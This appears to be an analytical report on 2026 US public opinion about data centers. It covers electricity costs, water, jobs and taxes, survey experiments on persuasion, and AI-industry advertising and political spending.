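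In July more than 200 utilities, cooperatives, developers and states joined the pledge. The 23 governors who signed are all Republicans. The White House says on the pledge's website that the signatories deliver about 80% of the power that American homes and businesses use, and that this protects 263 million people when a data center goes up nearby. The second figure counts the people who live where signatories operate, and nobody has measured how many of them have saved money.

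The pledge is not binding. Companies promise to "voluntarily negotiate" their rates, and governors promise to apply the principles "to the greatest extent possible." The text contains no penalties, deadlines or procedure for checking compliance. More signatures do not make the pledge enforceable, although the White House responds on its website to doubts about enforcement in The Wall Street Journal by saying that everyone who sets or pays power prices has now signed. The promises become legally binding only when a company puts them in a contract with its utility or state regulators write them into a rate.

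Some companies have signed such contracts. Meta will pay all the costs of connecting its data center in Richland Parish, Louisiana, according to the White House's *President Trump’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers* (2026). The fact sheet also credits the pledge with a projected $1.4 billion or more in customer savings in Indiana over 15 years and with a rate freeze in Georgia. Georgia Power already had a three-year freeze in August 2025, six months before Trump announced the pledge.

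If companies kept all five promises, the one about power supply would probably matter most. In the Texas model, line charges were only a third of the increase, so most of it would remain even if companies paid for the lines. New plants could hold down wholesale prices, but only if they opened at about the same time as the data centers, and the pledge includes no schedule.

Utilities may also build too much. Georgia's regulators approved an expansion of about $16 billion for Georgia Power to meet demand the utility expects. Georgia Tech notes that the cost must still be paid if that demand never appears. Contracts requiring data centers to pay whether or not they use the power would shift that risk away from households, which is the aim of the third commitment.

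### Water

Cornell University engineer Fengqi You told the Associated Press in an email that data centers' use of water is "nationally modest but potentially locally decisive" (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026, *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*).

Evaporating water is one cheap way to cool a data center, and it takes about 0.4 gallons for each kilowatt-hour of electricity the data center uses. US data centers used 192 billion kilowatt-hours in 2024. If they had all relied entirely on evaporation, they would have evaporated about 76 billion gallons that year, or 208 million gallons a day. Americans each use roughly 80 gallons a day at home, so this equals the household use of 2.6 million people, less than 1% of the population. The real amount was lower because many data centers cool their equipment partly or wholly by other means.

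A data center that draws a steady 100 megawatts, which is not large by 2026 standards, consumes 2.4 million kilowatt-hours a day. If it uses evaporative cooling, it also evaporates about 950,000 gallons of water a day, as much as 12,000 people use at home. That would add about 1 percent to household demand in a city of a million but double it in a town of 12,000.

Google's data centers in The Dalles, Oregon, a city of about 16,000, used 355 million gallons of water in 2021, or about 970,000 gallons a day. That was more than a quarter of all the water used in the city, according to figures that became public in 2022 after the city went to court to keep them secret.

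A yearly average can also understate the strain on the hottest days, when cooling evaporates more water and lawns and farms need more too. Whether a town can cope depends on its supply, because a large river may easily provide a million gallons a day, while the same demand would strain a shrinking aquifer.

Developers can avoid most of this water use by cooling with air or by recirculating water in sealed pipes. However, these systems often use more electricity, and many of the power plants that supply it also need cooling water. A promise to use no water on site may therefore move some of the water use elsewhere.

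AP-NORC asked about water supplies in the communities where data centers are built. Little evidence suggests that data centers will drain the nation's water, but worry about local supplies is reasonable for some projects and mistaken for others. Residents can't tell whether to worry about a project unless the developer discloses the cooling system and its expected water use on the hottest days. The Ratepayer Protection Pledge does not cover water.

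### Jobs and local taxes

Data centers employ thousands of workers during a few years of construction and far fewer once they are running. When Meta announced its $10 billion project in Richland Parish in December 2024, Louisiana's economic development agency expected 5,000 construction workers at the peak and 500 permanent jobs, or one permanent job for every $20 million invested. The job figures are forecasts by a state agency that wanted the project, so they may prove optimistic.

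Five hundred jobs would still matter in a parish of about 20,000 people if residents got them. Most of the 5,000 construction workers would have to come from elsewhere, because 5,000 is a quarter of the parish's population, including children. These workers would rent rooms and buy meals locally while the work lasted.

Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng of Georgia Tech compared changes in employment, wages and business activity in US counties where data centers opened. Benzinga reports that metropolitan counties got most of the gains, while many rural counties had only limited improvement, even with billion-dollar facilities. Rural counties probably have fewer of the contractors and suppliers that a data center uses, so more of the money goes elsewhere. Two-thirds of planned data centers are in rural areas, so the next host communities will likely gain less than metropolitan counties did.

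The tax benefits and costs of data centers often fall on different governments. A county collects property tax on the building and usually on the valuable equipment inside it. Virginia's legislative auditors reported in 2024 that data centers provided between less than 1% and 31% of local revenue in five localities with an established industry. In a county with a large cluster, this revenue can pay for schools or keep other taxes down, and data centers add no students to those schools.

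States give up sales tax on data centers' servers and other equipment. NationofChange reports that Good Jobs First, a group critical of business subsidies, cites estimates that these breaks cost Georgia $2.5 billion, Virginia $1.6 billion and Texas $1 billion in a single year. Companies replace servers every few years, so an exemption can keep costing money long after construction ends. The estimates count all the tax that states did not collect. The true loss is smaller if some data centers would have gone to another state without the exemption, but nobody knows how many would have.

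A county can therefore make a large net gain from a project that loses money for its state. Respondents in Pew's August poll split evenly on whether data centers help or hurt local tax revenue. That looks too pessimistic about counties, at least where local officials have not also waived the property tax.

The public's doubts about jobs are better supported. In an AP-NORC poll, 2 in 10 adults said data centers greatly benefit job creation. That is about right for construction work and for metropolitan counties, but too optimistic about permanent jobs in most rural counties. A quarter of respondents told Pew that data centers are bad for local jobs, but little evidence supports this unless they meant jobs lost to AI. Loudoun County's prosperity does not settle the question, because the county is a Washington suburb with many other sources of income and built up its data centers over decades.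 A rural county about to get its first data center has little in common with it.

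## Survey experiments on what changes minds

People who expect a data center to raise their bills are more likely to oppose one, but that does not show that promising lower bills would change their minds. Testing that requires making the promise and measuring the response. A university institute and several think tanks and advocacy groups ran versions of this test in 2026, and the studies with the weakest methods tended to find the largest shifts in opinion.

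In a survey experiment, researchers randomly give respondents different versions of a question or text. Suppose 2,000 people read that a planned data center will recycle its water and another 2,000 read nothing about water. If 35% of the first group and 30% of the second then support the project, the information raised support by about 5 points, because random assignment leaves no other systematic difference between the groups. A message test has no comparison group, since everyone reads the same argument and says whether it makes them more or less supportive.

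### What people would accept in return

In a June survey of more than 3,200 adults by the National Security Institute at the University of Virginia, 65% opposed a local data center and 2,642 did not support one. The institute began by asking those 2,642 to imagine a technology company negotiating with their local government over a one-time tax rebate for every resident, and to name the rebate that would make them "willing to say" they supported the project.

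The median answer was $10,000, but 22% of those asked wanted more than $1 million. They made up about 18% of the whole sample, roughly the same share as already supported a data center.

The institute calls support "costly" because a $10,000 rebate for every resident of a median-sized county would cost $240 million. A large developer may be able to afford that. In Richland Parish, Louisiana, which has about 20,000 people, the same rebate would cost $200 million, or 2% of the $10 billion Meta plans to spend on its data center there. If people did what they said they would, the rebate would win over half of the non-supporters and raise total support to almost 60%.

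The median amount people asked for rose with household income, from $10,000 for those earning under $75,000 a year to $25,000 for those earning up to $150,000 and $50,000 above that. This suggests that respondents gave the amounts some thought, but the payments were hypothetical. The question described a company that was ready to negotiate, which may have encouraged people to ask for more than they would accept. On the other hand, a real offer might strike some residents as a bribe, and the survey question would not capture that reaction.

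The UVA National Security Institute then ran a randomized experiment on what kind of local investment people would prefer. Its *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) describes the design but not the results. Researchers randomly assigned people to four conditions and asked for their views before and after. This design is much stronger than a message test because researchers can measure how far each person's views moved and compare the average change across conditions. Anything that affects everyone, such as irritation at answering the same question twice, cancels out. The institute's July survey of 1,991 adults also had experimental conditions, so it was probably the same study, with about 500 people in each condition.

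### Data centers, warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills

Another of the institute's experiments compared data centers with three other facilities that people often resist. Cole (2026), in *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers*, reports that researchers randomly assigned each of 809 adults to judge a data center, a distribution warehouse, a nuclear power plant or a landfill within 10 miles of their home. About 200 people judged each facility.

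People liked the warehouse most and the landfill least, and preferred the nuclear plant to the data center. With groups of 200, the margin of error for a difference between two percentages is about 10 points, so this experiment alone would be weak evidence for a close ranking. But Gallup's March poll also found much more opposition to a data center than to a nuclear plant.

The researchers also asked how much the facility would benefit respondents, their neighborhood, their town or city, their state and the country. People who expected benefits for their town were more willing to accept the facility. Data centers scored lowest on local benefits, below even landfills, and were the only facility whose expected benefits grew with distance from home. At the national level, they scored almost as well as nuclear plants.

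When respondents wrote down their thoughts, a third of those judging a warehouse mentioned jobs, always favorably. Only 15% of those judging a data center (about 30 people) mentioned jobs, and six of them were skeptical. The difference in how often jobs came up is too large to be due to chance, but six people are too few to say much about skepticism.

Respondents also rated whether each facility's builder would break promises, alter facts or hurt the community to get ahead. They considered data center developers the most opportunistic of the four and warehouse builders the least.

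The institute concludes that people who judge a data center are "passing judgment on the AI industry at large." In *UVA study says fears about data centers aren't really about data centers*, Kutner (2026) quotes Maura Austin, one of the institute's researchers, as saying people were "channeling that resistance into data centers." A general dislike of big technology companies can't be the whole explanation, because people accept warehouses even though warehouses remind them of Amazon.

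However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of AI. Random assignment shows that people react differently to the four facilities, but a data center differs from a warehouse in its water use, electricity use and number of permanent jobs as well as its connection with AI. To separate these effects, researchers would have to describe the same building, with the same jobs, water use and electricity use, and vary only what its servers did.

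Change Research came closer to this in April, when it tested two descriptions, only one of which mentioned AI. Local opposition was about 65% with either description. This is evidence against the institute's conclusion, but it isn't strong if most people already had AI in mind.

Other evidence is mixed. Public First found that people who think AI is bad for society are also more negative about other kinds of development, but that the gap is far wider for data centers, which favors the institute's reading. Andy Masley, a researcher who reviewed several polls in August, reached the opposite conclusion. Tom's Hardware's *Polls reveal local utility hikes and noise drive US data center protests* quotes him attributing the opposition to "object-level local environmental and economic harms." His explanation fits the Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys, in which opposition grew while views of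 AI hardly changed.

Distrust of the AI industry probably contributes. But the experiment's results also fit the simpler explanation that people expect to bear the drawbacks of a data center while others get the benefits. An advertisement about AI's usefulness would not address that complaint, since respondents already accepted that data centers benefit the country.

The UVA National Security Data and Policy Institute is not neutral. It treats public opinion as a resource the United States needs to win "the fight for U.S. AI dominance," and its *Advanced computing* page invites companies to join an industry consortium. But someone hoping to encourage data center construction would be unlikely to choose these findings.

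### The Rainey Center's message tests

The Rainey Center (2026), a think tank, reported the largest persuasive effects but did not use comparison groups. It polled 1,010 registered voters online on May 15–18 and found that 29% had a favorable view of data centers and 48% an unfavorable one. It then gave all of them the same information and asked whether the information changed their view.

One statement said that modern data centers recycle water much as car washes do, and that many fill their cooling systems once and reuse the water for up to 10 years. After reading it, 37% said they were more supportive and 6% less supportive, a net shift of 31 points. The net shift was 28 points for a statement about community benefits such as local jobs and investment funds, and 33 points for a question about upgrades to the local electric grid.

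The Ratepayer Protection Pledge produced a net shift of 22 points, but the center's question told voters that companies were "required to build their own power." The pledge is voluntary, so the shift measures the reaction to a legal requirement that does not exist. When the center told the same voters two questions later that the pledge was voluntary, only 15% thought a voluntary pledge was sufficient, while 61% wanted Congress to make it law.

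The Rainey Center also tested eight arguments for data centers, asking whether each made people more or less likely to support construction. All eight had positive scores. In July it polled another 1,017 registered voters and asked them to choose between pairs of arguments (*Jobs Wins the Argument*, 2026).

| Argument for data centers | May: net "more likely to support" | July: share of pairings won |
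|---|---|---|
| Critics have spread lies, and new data centers bring their own power and recycle water | +37 | 57% |
| Their taxes lower local property taxes | +36 | Not given |
| They create blue-collar jobs | +35 | 65% |
| AI can keep prices low | +33 | 57% |
| AI will keep the economy growing | +31 | 60% |
| Without them, China will win the AI arms race | +30 | 40% |
| They make streaming and email storage cheap | +26 | 34% |
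| Without them, Americans' data will end up in China | +24 | 39% |

In the May poll, the best and worst arguments were only 13 points apart. In July, when people had to choose between two arguments, the China arguments and the one about streaming lost most of their pairings. The arguments ranked in roughly the same order in both polls, so message tests may be useful for picking the better of two advertisements, though they are much less useful for predicting whether either would work.

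The argument that scored highest in May also included the claim that new data centers bring their own power, a false generalization that Trump repeated in August.

### Why these answers overstate persuasion

The Rainey Center says opposition to data centers rests on "a foundation of misinformation that crumbles when voters get the facts," but its tests can't show this. One reason is that respondents have to guess how much the new information changed their views, because they don't know what they would have answered without it. Many probably choose "more supportive" just to say that recycling water is a good thing.

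People who already like data centers can also say they are more supportive. If all of the 29% with a favorable view said so after reading about water, then only 8% of the sample said so without already having a favorable view. The number of newly persuaded people could be higher, but a net shift of 31 points doesn't mean that support rose by 31 points, or that it rose at all.

Message tests also present only one side. The water statement left out the extra electricity that recirculating systems often use, which opponents at a town meeting would bring up.

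In the same poll, the argument about the AI arms race with China had a net score of +30 on its own, but more voters put local concerns first when asked to weigh the two. The center told voters that companies might build data centers in China if the United States didn't build enough, then asked them to choose. Only 28% wanted to make building at home easier, while 48% would prioritize local concerns about electricity and water, even if more data centers went overseas. The gap was 20 points, up from 10 in February.

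Finally, people in these experiments answer within seconds of reading the argument. An advertiser needs the effect to last through weeks of news and conversations with neighbors, until a council hearing or an election. Annenberg's repeated interviews suggest that people's answers about data centers change considerably over a few months even without a campaign.

The Rainey Center asked the same question early and late in its May poll. At first, 57% of respondents were more concerned about the risks of AI than excited by its opportunities. They then read three rebuttals to the fear that AI will destroy jobs, including the point that unemployment had stayed at about 4%. By the end, 59% were more concerned. This before-and-after comparison found no persuasion, though a message test might well have reported some. Opinions about AI may, however, be harder to change than opinions about data centers.

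In November, voters took the restrictive side in all 42 local ballot questions that *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (2026) identified. Places that hold such votes may be unusually hostile to data centers to begin with, but the results are another reason to doubt that opposition fades as soon as people learn a few facts.

### Changing the project instead of the message

Some pollsters asked people whether they would accept a data center, then asked again with a condition attached, instead of asking them how much their views had changed.

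In June the AI Policy Institute, which favors stronger regulation of AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters. Its *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) reports that 57% would keep a data center out of their community if it had no AI-specific rules, and 21% would allow it. With safety rules, 38% would keep it out and 47% would allow it.

The 57% is close to what other pollsters found that summer with neutral questions, so the mention of missing rules probably didn't inflate it much. Rules about AI reduced opposition by 19 points, even though they would do nothing about a data center's noise or water use. This suggests more strongly than the Virginia experiment that some people object to AI itself.

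The 47% figure for people who would allow a regulated data center is less reliable, because acceptance ranged from under half to about three-quarters depending on the alternatives offered. When the institute asked respondents to choose between a regulated and an unregulated data center, 74% chose the regulated one and 6% the unregulated one, though some of them may not have wanted either. The institute also reports that 72% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans would accept a data center with safety rules, which must come from a different question than the 47%.

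Climate groups found an even larger effect for clean energy. Global Strategy Group's *Americans hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026), a memo for America Is All In, reports an April survey of 1,003 registered voters, with extra interviews in some groups. Net support for a local data center was −9 points. It rose to +31 if the data center ran on clean energy instead of fossil fuels, but fell to −21 with new coal plants and −18 with diesel or gas generators beside the data center. Climate Power's *GSG Data Center Survey Memo* (2026) covers the same survey.

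The promise of clean energy also raised the share of voters who thought a local data center would have a positive effect or no effect on their utility bills, from 35% to 53%. Voters may have believed that wind and solar are cheaper, or the promise may have made the whole project sound more responsible. Either way, they answered as if the promise would be kept.

Both sponsors want more wind and solar power, and the question contrasted those sources with fossil fuels, which made the difference obvious. The direction of the result is still believable. The Rainey Center, whose memo is mostly advice on how to win support for data centers, found that solar power with batteries was voters' top choice for powering a nearby data center, at 25%, compared with 9% for natural gas.

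In rural counties with disputes over data centers, where developers most need support, a majority also backed a data center that ran on clean energy, but support was lower than elsewhere.

Almost any project becomes popular if it comes with a large enough benefit. The Revolving Door Project, a group that criticizes corporate influence on government, describes a poll by the Democratic pollster David Shor in which 31% supported a local AI data center and 44% opposed one. Shor then asked about a data center that would cut property taxes by 10%, and 59% supported it while 18% opposed it. The group says Shor appears to have made up the 10%. Shor defended the figure by pointing to Loudoun County, Virginia, which has far more data centers than most counties will ever have.

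Similarly, *People against data centers are really opposed to a 'bad bargain'* (Fernandez, 2026) reported in September that three-quarters of respondents in a survey would, unsurprisingly, be more supportive if developers offset people's costs instead of raising them. Developers and officials can use these results to decide what sort of deal to offer, but an advertisement can't provide a tax cut or a solar farm.

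### Forced choices

In Public First's August survey for ITIF, 46% of respondents opposed a local data center. Public First also asked respondents to choose between different kinds of data center. Water use influenced their choices most, ahead of permanent jobs. People inclined to oppose a data center cared most about resources.

The Rainey Center's July poll, in which jobs beat every other argument, asked people to compare reasons for supporting data centers, while Public First asked them to compare data centers. This difference may explain why the results seem to conflict. Jobs may be supporters' best argument for a project, while heavy water use may be the fastest way to lose everyone else. Gallup found the same division in April, when supporters mostly mentioned jobs and opponents mentioned resources.

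Climate Power's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution* describes a winter poll that asked people to choose between paired worries. Utility costs came first, and people chose energy consumption 59% of the time. The leading worry depends partly on which alternatives a pollster includes, but neither poll suggests that jobs would outweigh concerns about resources and costs.

ITIF has an interest in the poll's results. It presented the poll at an event, *Can the United States Win the AI Race* (2026), which treated local opposition as a possible obstacle to American leadership in AI. The results don't help that argument much, since they suggest that people want data centers to use less water and provide no evidence that appealing to national strength works.

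*How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support* reports a randomized experiment in Germany in which some people first read about digital sovereignty, the idea that a country should control its own computing. This raised support for building more data centers only marginally. Germans may respond differently from Americans, but the result is consistent with the Rainey Center's July poll, in which arguments about China did poorly. The study also included a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between projects whose features vary at random, to estimate how much each feature matters.

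### What an advertiser could take from this

In May only 9% of voters had heard about the signing of the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, so an ad about it could tell most voters something new. Jobs were the most popular argument among every group the Rainey Center examined, and an accurate statement about low water use would address one of opponents' main complaints. These results could justify trying a modest campaign for a project that would offer local jobs and use little water, but they give no reason to expect shifts of 20 or 30 points.

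Another problem for a national campaign, which none of the message tests measured, is that viewers can see who paid for it. Respondents read the water statement as a fact from a pollster, but on television it would come from the industry or a group defending it. In Global Strategy Group's survey, net trust to look out for people when building data centers was −27 for AI companies and −18 for technology companies, compared with +11 for local elected officials. The Rainey Center found in July that family members, farmers and small business owners were the most persuasive messengers, and that every institutional messenger was weak.

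Advertisers could test whether an advertisement changes support for data centers before buying airtime. They would show the finished advertisement, with its sponsor's name, to a random half of a sample and something unrelated to the other half, and ask everyone a few weeks later whether they would support a data center near their home.

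## The AI industry's advertising campaigns and the reasons for them

On August 31, 2026, Build American AI announced a campaign to defend data centers. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reported that the group had about $50 million in cash and would start in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. The group planned to pay for advertisements, grassroots organizing, research, press work and public education.

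Build American AI took a much softer line than Trump's "backwards and poor" post, which appeared the same day. The group argued that the country should build what it needs to lead the world in AI while protecting families and the environment, and that construction "must benefit communities first." It named Colorado, Georgia and Texas as models for other states. Texas was an odd choice for a group that wants more data centers, since Governor Abbott had halted grid approvals four weeks earlier. Build American AI said Abbott struck the right balance by making companies pay for what they consume.

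The group began with a different purpose. In October 2025, when it was a new offshoot of the super PAC Leading the Future, Axios expected it to run issue advertising for federal regulation of AI in place of state laws (*AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*, 2025). As a nonprofit, it does not have to name its donors. *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (Moore, 2026) links it to the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna.

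The $50 million often repeated in news reports was the amount Build American AI had in the bank, not the amount it had spent. Ecarma (2026), in *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers*, writes that the group "is spending tens of millions of dollars," but gives no figure for it other than that balance. Build American AI did not have to report before the election how much of the money it had spent on advertisements.

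### The data center companies' own groups

The Data Center Coalition, the industry's largest trade association, was already advertising. Its members include Microsoft, Google and Meta. Since 2024 it has set up state groups such as Virginia Connects and Connected Ohio, and by September 2026 there were eight. The newest, Connected Georgia, began a publicity campaign in late July (Rocha, 2026, *Pro-data center group launches in Georgia to try to win over critics*).

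The groups run nearly identical advertisements under names that suggest local campaigns. *Pro-data center industry group behind ad campaign in Oregon, six other states* (Baumhardt, 2026) describes a 30-second Oregon advertisement showing a family cooking, a nurse and a business owner. A narrator says data centers are "unlocking a smarter power grid for our communities," investing billions in clean energy and creating good-paying jobs. The advertisement ends with the line "Oregon's data centers: committed to paying their costs, so Oregon families don't." The groups in the other states use a similar line.

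Spokespeople for Oregon Connects would not tell Baumhardt who paid for the advertisements. Federal broadcasting records show part of the cost. North Carolina Connects spent nearly $370,000 on more than 740 television advertisements in about a month, mostly in July. The whole coalition spent a little over $250,000 on advertising in all of 2024. The Virginia and Pennsylvania groups also spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on television. Baumhardt found no television spending yet in the records for Oregon, Ohio or Indiana.

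These groups also advertise online. Moore counted nearly 54 million YouTube views for the advertisements in five states. One person can account for many views, so fewer people saw them than that, and view counts do not measure persuasion.

Four data center developers (Compass, Digital Realty, Vantage and QTS) formed another group, Infrastructure for America. On September 2 it announced a campaign to "shape the public conversation," according to CoStar News' *Developers, tech billionaires seek to turn tide of data center resistance* (2026). Chris Crosby, the head of Compass, said the test of a developer was whether it "pays its share and keeps its word" after construction ends. An older lobbying group, the AI Infrastructure Coalition, represents businesses from chipmakers to data center operators. It emphasized American jobs when it started in November 2025, according to Axios' *AI Infrastructure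 Coalition launches to push pro-AI policies* (2025).

### What the advertisements said about bills, water and jobs

Electricity bills were the public's most common specific worry, and the state groups' advertisements addressed them. According to Moore, some said that "across the nation, data centers are paying their own energy costs." Data centers do pay for the electricity they use, but the dispute is over who pays for the power lines and plants that utilities build for them. Mike Jacobs, an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, told Moore that in most cases before regulators, data centers were not covering the cost of new power plants. His organization had also found that utilities in seven states spread the cost of nearly all new data center connections among their customers. The advertisements' claim would mislead viewers who took it to mean that data centers add nothing to anyone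 else's bill.

"Committed to paying their costs" is easier to defend because it describes a promise. The promise has some legal backing in Oregon, where lawmakers and regulators have told utilities to put data centers in a separate customer class so that households do not subsidize them. But "costs" could also include taxes. Juan Carlos Ordóñez of the Oregon Center for Public Policy, a left-leaning research group, pointed out that data center owners in the state accept hundreds of millions of dollars in property tax breaks each year.

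Nearly all of the industry's material included claims about jobs. The state groups promised "good-paying jobs" without saying how many or for how long. In Hillsboro, Oregon, the 11 largest data centers owned by technology companies will receive an average of $294,000 in property tax breaks this tax year for each full-time employee, Baumhardt reports. The figure is high because data centers contain a lot of equipment and employ few people. A county could still benefit financially if the equipment brought in enough tax despite the breaks.

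Build American AI went further in a social media post about construction workers, writing that "their jobs are not temporary." Ecarma objects that most of the jobs data centers create directly are temporary construction work, and that even a large data center typically needs fewer than 200 permanent staff. These claims can both be true. An electrician may work steadily for years by moving from site to site, but each town loses that job when its data center opens, and residents who doubt that data centers bring local employment are concerned with the jobs that remain in their town.

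Water got less attention. Josh Levi, the coalition's president, said Oregon Connects wanted to explain responsible water use, among other subjects, but the lines Baumhardt quotes from its advertisement are about power, jobs and costs. The investor Gavin Baker made the industry's fullest argument on water as part of a six-part case for data centers on X, which reached a wide audience when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and other technology leaders shared it. According to Axios, Baker argued that sealed cooling loops and recycled water can sharply reduce fresh water use, and that governments should require them for new projects. His argument about electricity bills relied on special rates for large users, and his example on taxes was Quincy, Washington, where data centers make up more than half of the local property-tax base.

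Baker's argument partly depends on rules that many places have not adopted. Baker argues for building data centers under certain conditions, which is also what survey respondents were most willing to accept. A 30-second advertisement that says the industry already pays its way leaves out those conditions.

Much of Build American AI's paid advertising promoted a national AI plan rather than data centers. The Facebook advertisements that Ecarma describes asked people to sign a letter to Congress calling for such a plan, including investment in the power grid and chipmaking. One from August read, "When AI rules vary from state to state, innovation grinds to a halt." Others said that America must lead the AI race or promised "a more inclusive economy." Ecarma's examples of the group defending data centers by name come from its unpaid social media posts, including one that began "Data centers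 are not evil." These examples are only a selection, but they suggest that the group kept promoting its original cause after it took up data centers.

The appeals to national strength are surprising because arguments about China had done poorly in the Rainey Center's July poll. Build American AI may have had other evidence, or it may have aimed these advertisements at people likely to write to Congress, whose views may differ from the average voter's.

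### Super PAC advertisements that left out AI

Super PACs funded by the AI industry spent most of their known money on individual candidates, usually without mentioning data centers or AI. One of them, Leading the Future, works through two affiliates: American Mission, which backs Republicans, and Think Big, which backs Democrats. Before the Texas primary in March, American Mission spent about $372,000 on an advertisement calling Chris Gober, a Republican running for the House, a "MAGA warrior" who "knows how to win a fight." The advertisement mentioned technology only to say that Gober supported investing in it to "defeat China," the Texas Tribune (2026) reported.

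Wieder's *'I got crushed'* found the same pattern on both sides of the AI debate and in both parties. One super PAC told Utah Republicans that Trump had praised Representative Celeste Maloy. Another told Oregon Democrats that Representative Val Hoyle was "standing up to big pharma." Neither message gave viewers any sign that AI industry money had paid for it.

The sponsor of an advertisement like this wants the candidate to win and be grateful, so it uses whatever issues voters in that district already care about and doesn't try to change their minds about AI. These advertisements therefore can't have done much to change opinion of data centers in either direction, however much they cost.

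Leading the Future did mention AI when it attacked Alex Bores, a New York state assemblymember running for the House. Bores had written the RAISE Act, a state law that requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In an early advertisement, the group argued that such laws would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation," according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). A CNBC article republished by Rep. Lieu's office reports that Leading the Future supported the final RAISE Act after Governor Hochul weakened it, but still opposed Bores because he had wanted a stricter version.

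### AI money in favor of regulation

Some of the industry's political money supported stricter rules for AI. Public First, a network unrelated to the polling firm of the same name, started a few months after Leading the Future to oppose it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave it $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also given millions of dollars to an associated nonprofit, Public First Action, on the condition that none of it goes toward elections. The condition may have limited effect, because a gift that pays for a nonprofit's other work can free up other donors' money for elections.

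In July, Public First Action announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). The project was about AI regulation, not data centers. A voter could easily favor one network's position on AI laws and still dislike the data centers that Anthropic and OpenAI both depend on.

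The two networks' largest contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where Public First supported Bores and Leading the Future opposed him. Sledge counted $21.3 million in spending from the two networks. Fortune (2026) reported $19 million in support of Bores and $8 million against, but its figures included other super PACs that favor AI safety. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote.

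Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on data centers, so neither network could claim much of a victory. Leading the Future had spent about $8 million to defeat a candidate who held much the same views as Lasher. On election night, Lasher told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

### How much money there was

The table separates groups that defended data centers from those that backed candidates.

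| Group | Known backers | Main subject of its advertising | Sums on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build American AI | Undisclosed, with ties to Leading the Future's donors | AI regulation and data centers | About $50 million in cash on August 31 |
| Data Center Coalition's state groups | Undisclosed, though the coalition includes Microsoft, Google and Meta | Data centers | Nearly $370,000 on television in North Carolina in about a month |
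| Infrastructure for America | Compass, Digital Realty, Vantage and QTS | Data centers | No amount published at its launch |
| Leading the Future and its affiliates | Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans | Candidates | About $10 million in the general election, after larger sums in the primaries |
| Public First and its affiliates | Amodei and others | Candidates and AI safeguards | $1.1 million in the general election by October 26 |

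AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole election cycle, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The figure comes from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White. The total includes both networks and other AI groups, and more than half went to primaries that ended before the data center campaign began.

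A larger figure of $250 million also appeared after the election. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains that this figure combines AI and cryptocurrency spending, and that crypto groups spent $170 million of it. That leaves about $80 million for AI, in line with the tracker.

None of these totals, including the $79 million, measures advertising for data centers. Super PACs must report their candidate advertising, so it is well documented, but it hardly mentioned data centers. Most of the advertising that defended data centers came from nonprofits, which report little before an election, so the total spent on it isn't public.

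Fundraising totals are also hard to reconcile. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that Leading the Future announced in April that it and its affiliated groups had raised more than $140 million. By early September, the super PAC's own filings showed $75.1 million. Outsiders can't check the larger figure because it covers several groups, including some that do not publish their donors. A handful of people supplied most of the super PAC's money. Andreessen and Horowitz gave it $25 million each, Stan reports, and the Brockmans gave $25 million in 2025.

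For some of the disclosed spending, the filings do not show which firms did the work. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's investigation, American Mission paid $17.4 million through a Delaware company called Summit Ridge Media Group, and Think Big paid $21.3 million through another, Lantern Production Consultants, for advertising production, airtime and consulting. In May the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, complained to the Federal Election Commission that this arrangement broke disclosure rules. Leading the Future has defended its methods as legal. The commission did not have enough members in office to rule on the complaint.

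The $79 million also leaves out contests for governor and state legislatures. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reported in August that super PACs on both sides of the AI debate were trying to influence some of these races. Meta has its own super PACs for state politics, the best known of which is the American Technology Excellence Project. TechRadar reported that Nvidia also set up a political committee, though it collects contributions from employees. For all these reasons, the published totals are minimums.

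### The reasons the groups gave

The groups' public explanation was that people didn't understand data centers. Levi said Oregon Connects existed to explain how they operate, why they matter to daily life and how the industry uses water and pays for energy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed the companies, saying in early September that they had done a "horrendous job of explaining themselves to the American people" and needed to convince the public that the benefits would not go to a small group.

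Build American AI also said its campaign would grow as state legislatures prepared bills for their 2027 sessions. By then New York, Texas and hundreds of local governments had restricted data centers. The group was probably at least as worried about state lawmakers as about voters, since a campaign meant only to influence the November vote would have had no reason to expand afterwards.

Some of the industry's supporters suggested that foreign influence was partly behind the opposition. Build American AI blamed "data center panic" partly on foreign adversaries and wrote that networks aligned with China had helped stall $23.6 billion of AI infrastructure in 14 states. Ecarma calls the report behind that figure dubious. Briceno (2026) reported that in May the pro-energy group Power the Future had asked Congress to investigate what it called a "billionaire-funded, and potentially foreign-backed"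 campaign against data centers.

Outside money may well have funded some protests, but it can't explain the polls. In Annenberg's summer poll, majorities of both parties opposed a local data center, and most of those opponents had probably never been to a protest. Even if Build American AI's $23.6 billion claim were entirely right, that is small compared with the $156 billion of development that, by one estimate, local opposition blocked or delayed in 2025, so most of the stalled construction would need another explanation.

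Axios described the campaign as a bet that voters will accept data centers if companies cover their own costs, local governments collect taxes from them and residents have a say. The survey results support that premise better than the idea that opponents are misinformed. Build American AI could not set such conditions itself and could only praise politicians who did.

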